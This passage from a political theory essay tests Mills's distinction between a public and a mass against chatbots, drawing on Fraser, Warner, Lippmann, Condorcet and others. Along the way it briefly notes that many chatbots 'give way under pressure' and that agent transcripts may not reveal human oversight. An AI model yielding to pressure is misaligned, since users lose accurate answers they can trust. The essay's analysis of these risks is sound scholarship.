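Fraser (1990), in *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, directed her criticism at Habermas, but much of it applies to Mills. Drawing on the historians Joan Landes, Mary Ryan and Geoff Eley, she showed that the celebrated publics of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries excluded women, men without property and, in many cases, people of other races. Those people had publics of their own, and Fraser concluded that the middle-class public "was never *the* public". In North America, for example, women who could not vote formed reform societies, joined workers' protests and marched.

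Mills wrote that property, education, sex and age had restricted the old political public, but he treated this mainly as a fact about its size. His first criterion also overlooks the people who were excluded. Suppose that 200 men attend a town meeting and 40 of them speak, while the town's 200 women have to stay at home. The ratio is one speaker to five hearers, because people outside the hall don't count as hearers. Counting everyone the vote binds gives one speaker to ten. This simple correction suits Mills's purpose better than his own count does.

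Fraser's other objections are harder to fix with arithmetic. She argued that admitting everyone is not enough, because more powerful groups set the accepted style of speech, and people who lack it get interrupted or ignored. A letter written by a chatbot may get a tenant a hearing, but Fraser thought that taking part means speaking "in one's own voice", and a tenant who needs a chatbot to write the letter is still not doing that. If everyone uses the same tool, officials may become even less willing to read anything in another style.

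Fraser also denied that a single public for everyone is the best arrangement in an unequal society. People with less power need places to talk among themselves, which she called "subaltern counterpublics". American feminists used theirs to invent terms such as "sexism" and "date rape", and then took these terms to a wider audience. Fraser doubted that any common forum could be culturally neutral. Her argument counts against a single chatbot for everyone, even if its makers try hard to be fair, because the standard of reasonable tone built into it must come from some particular culture.

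Mills is less exposed to this point than Habermas, since he wrote of a community of publics, in the plural. Fraser still considered something like Habermas's idea indispensable for criticising existing democracies.

### Bell's case against the mass society

The American sociologist Daniel Bell attacked the theory of mass society in a 1956 essay, the same year *The Power Elite* appeared. He thought that the theory's supporters used "mass" in several incompatible senses and that their complaint was based more on nostalgia than on evidence. He pointed out that Americans belonged to at least 200,000 voluntary associations, with a combined membership of nearly 80 million, which suggested that they were not isolated individuals.

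Bell was mainly answering European writers such as José Ortega y Gasset, who feared that the masses had become too powerful. Mills rejected that fear in his own chapter and argued that ordinary people had too little power. He had also considered the associations. He thought they grew in order to become effective, and that their members lost influence over them as a result. The leaders spent their time with other leaders and began to organise the opinions they were supposed to represent.

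Mills thought a useful association had to let its members form reasonable opinions and act, and be strong enough to make a difference. A group of a dozen tenants can meet the first two conditions but may be too weak to meet the third. A national tenants' federation may be strong enough, but a member in one small town can hardly change its policy. Counting members, as Bell did, does not show how many associations meet all three conditions.

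Bell's objection still applies to chatbots. Nobody can infer from a chatbot's design that its users form a mass, just as Mills's contemporaries could not infer this about viewers from the number of television sets. A person who types alone at night may also belong to a union and a church and have an argumentative family. Mills's criteria can describe what a medium contributes to a society, but judging the society also requires considering everything else its members belong to.

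### Whether democracy needs conversation

Other critics question why Mills valued answering back so highly. In *Speaking into the Air* (1999), the American media historian John Durham Peters contrasts two models of communication. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that a reader who questions a text only gets the same words back, and that a writer cannot choose who reads them. He prefers conversation, in which a speaker fits the words to one listener. In the Gospels, Jesus tells of a sower who scatters seed on every kind of ground and leaves it to grow or not. Peters defends the sower's model because conversation can be oppressive, since the listener has to answer and a skilled speaker can gain a hold over them. Someone who addresses everybody alike leaves each hearer free to interpret the words as they like, or to ignore them.

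A chatbot would have met both of Socrates's complaints about writing, because it answers questions and adapts to the person asking. That is a reason for caution, by Peters's argument. One merit of a radio speech was that a million people heard the same words. If the speaker lied, some listener knew better, and the newspapers could quote the lie the next morning. When a chatbot words its claims differently for each user, critics have no common text to quote.

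Mills did not object to one-way speech as such. He contrasted the mass media with "Tom Paine's world of pamphleteering", and pamphlets are as one-way as radio. But a reader who disagreed with Paine could find a printer and publish a reply, while few radio listeners could broadcast one. Peters defends one-way speech, but his defence does not extend to a small group owning all the transmitters.

In his 1997 article "Why Conversation Is Not the Soul of Democracy", the American sociologist Michael Schudson distinguished sociable conversation, which people enjoy among equals who share their outlook, from the talk by which people with different values solve a common problem. Problem-solving talk needs rules, often takes place in front of strangers, and is frequently uncomfortable. Schudson held that laws and institutions make such talk possible, so conversation is more a product of democracy than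 its source.

*AI and Democratic Publics* makes the related complaint that research on AI has paid too much attention to deliberation and to assemblies of randomly chosen citizens. It favors studying lasting publics and how they shape what people do together.

Mills can accept most of this. His third criterion makes discussion worth little unless it leads to action, and a town meeting has a chair, an agenda and a vote. Schudson's distinction is a bigger problem for the quick test, which finds a public wherever discussion prevails over the formal media. Chatbots are very good at sociable conversation. They are patient and pick up the user's tone, and many give way under pressure, but none of these traits should count towards classing them as a public.

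### Talk among strangers

The literary scholar Michael Warner would say that a chat with a machine does not belong on Mills's scale. In *Publics and Counterpublics* (2002), he describes a public as a relation among strangers that forms when people pay attention to the same discourse as it circulates. No single text or voice can create a public. It requires texts that answer earlier texts, and an audience whose members the writers do not know. On this view, a dinner party is not a public either, because nobody at the table is addressing strangers.

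Warner's definition explains why the chat window seems a poor fit for Mills's second criterion. The user's words stay in the window, and they join a public only if the user posts the exchange or repeats its argument in a letter to the newspaper. Fraser makes circulation part of her definition too, since she holds that speaking as a member of a public means sending one's words "into ever widening arenas".

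Mills and Warner disagree about the dinner party, which Mills would have counted as a primary public, but they disagree less about society as a whole. The circles in Mills's classic democracy would have been separate private conversations if people had not carried opinions between them. He left this movement of opinions out of his four criteria, presumably because in 1956 he could assume that people who talked at supper would also talk at work.

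### The case for a reliable central source

All these critics want citizens to talk or listen a good deal. Walter Lippmann, whom Dewey had set out to answer, expected less of citizens. He proposed "intelligence bureaus" whose experts would gather facts and explain them to officials and the public.

In his March 2026 essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", the philosopher Dan Williams argues that chatbots now do this work. As the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya summarises the essay, civil services, science agencies and professional journalism carried out part of Lippmann's plan after 1945, and social media then ended their dominance. On this account, chatbots restore the influence of expert opinion and have advantages over human experts, because they can answer one person's unusual question, respond to doubts endlessly, and correct people without making them feel small. Roper (2026), in *Can AI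 save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes Williams's description of language models as "a technocratising force" and welcomes the prospect.

Some evidence supports part of this. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch tested the most widely used chatbots with data from tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and society, and found that all of them nudged people away from the extremes. But moderate positions aren't always accurate; in American politics in 1850, for example, the moderate position was to compromise over slavery.

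In *Power to the laypeople!*, Page (2026) expects AI to weaken experts. His example is Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 and answered a critic on television by saying that he was a doctor and a scientist. The two forecasts are compatible, because if viewers can ask a chatbot what other studies found, Raoult loses authority while expert opinion as a whole gains it.

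A theorem by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet helps show when a central source would beat a crowd. Suppose 101 people vote on a factual question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, which is better than a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. A real crowd would do less well, because people influence one another. If each person has only a 45% chance, the majority will be right about 16% of the time, and the town would do far better to ask the chatbot. Lippmann's case is therefore strong on technical questions that mislead most people, but weak on questions that residents can answer better than any bureau, such as which flats have dangerous wiring.

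The theorem also leaves out what happens after a mistake. On the one question in ten that the chatbot gets wrong, everyone who relied on it makes the same mistake, and there may be nobody left with a reason to object. According to Hvylya, Williams concedes that experts are often biased and wrong, that chatbots may reduce the diversity of opinion, and that the old objections to Lippmann still stand. Lippmann wanted his bureaus to serve the public, whereas a chatbot company has to make money.

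Mills agreed with Lippmann that people depend on others for most of what they know, and wrote that nobody can know more than a small part of the social world at first hand. But he thought that in a democracy, the people who bear the consequences of decisions must know enough to hold the decision-makers to account. A central source can supply much of that knowledge, though even a very good one needs critics who do not depend on it, because people cannot rely on it alone to learn about its failings.

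### Four questions for a medium that answers

These objections suggest a way to repair the test. Mills's third criterion, whether opinion leads to action, can stay because it concerns people's power outside the medium. One could then ask four questions about the medium itself, counting everyone its messages affect. The table applies these questions to the town meeting and the radio network to check that they still distinguish a clear public from a clear mass. It also shows what a chatbot would need to count as a public.

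| Question | Town meeting | Radio network in 1956 | What a chatbot would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a reply reach other listeners? | Yes, everyone in the hall | Rarely, if a presenter reads out a letter | A way to attach an objection and its reasons to the answers other users get |
| Can users contest the tuning? | Yes, they choose the chair and can vote on procedure | Hardly, beyond complaints to the network or the licensing agency | A procedure for challenging a rule, with a decision that binds the company |
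| Are there independent rivals? | Usually, such as a newspaper or another gathering | A few networks with similar programmes | Other systems with different faults, which users can switch to |
| Is control visible? | Mostly, though officials may prepare the agenda in private | Partly; listeners know the sponsor but not what editors cut | Published instructions, and outsiders who can check them |

The question about replies comes from Warner and Fraser and fills the gap in Mills's idea of answering back. It can conflict with his condition that replies bring no reprisals, because an employer may also see an objection that other people can read. Users would need to be free to choose which objections to publish, and to publish them without their names.

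Contesting the tuning requires more than sending comments to the companies. In *AI and the Future of Finding Information* (2026), two researchers suggest that scholars should worry less about how biased AI is and more about what specific feedback they can give the companies. Good feedback may improve the answers, but the companies can ignore it, as they could ignore comments in their public consultations.

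Independent rivals are the best answer to Lippmann, since a rival with different faults can help people discover that a trusted source is wrong. Rivals also partly make up for a lack of say, because a company that fears losing customers may listen to them without any formal procedure. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving for a rival "exit" and having a say "voice".

The question about visible control draws on Mills's distinction between authority and manipulation. Findlay (2026), in *What happens when we start asking AI instead of each other?*, calls for audits of what each model "knows". An audit could detect influences that no published rule mentions, such as marketers' efforts to get their clients into chatbots' answers. But visibility achieves little on its own. A state broadcaster that printed its censorship rules would pass this question and could still fail the other three.

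This is only a proposal, and people could reasonably disagree about what counts as a yes. It also has no rule about who is speaking, and one kind of case makes such a rule hard to write.

Suppose that every tenant and landlord in a town tells an AI agent their opinion on rents and sends it to argue on a network like Moltbook. The agents reply to one another where all the other agents can see. People can rewrite their own agent's instructions and vote on the network's rules. The agents run on several models with different faults, and anyone can read their instructions. The answer to each of the test's four questions is yes, and the agents represent people with a real stake, but no tenant has listened to a landlord.

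Counting only people as speakers would not fully repair the test, because people can speak through others. Citizens in Mills's classic democracy spoke through members of parliament, and a tenant who finds writing difficult may dictate a complaint to a chatbot and still be the complaint's author. Other tenants might approve each message before their agent posts it, read a weekly summary, or forget that they have an agent. At some point the tenant is no longer the one speaking, and we can't identify that point using the four questions.

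An observer could not find that point by reading the debate either. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that Moltbook's public record does not show how much of its early activity humans prompted and how much came from the agents themselves. The town's network could produce the same transcript whether the tenants followed every exchange that week or none of them looked.
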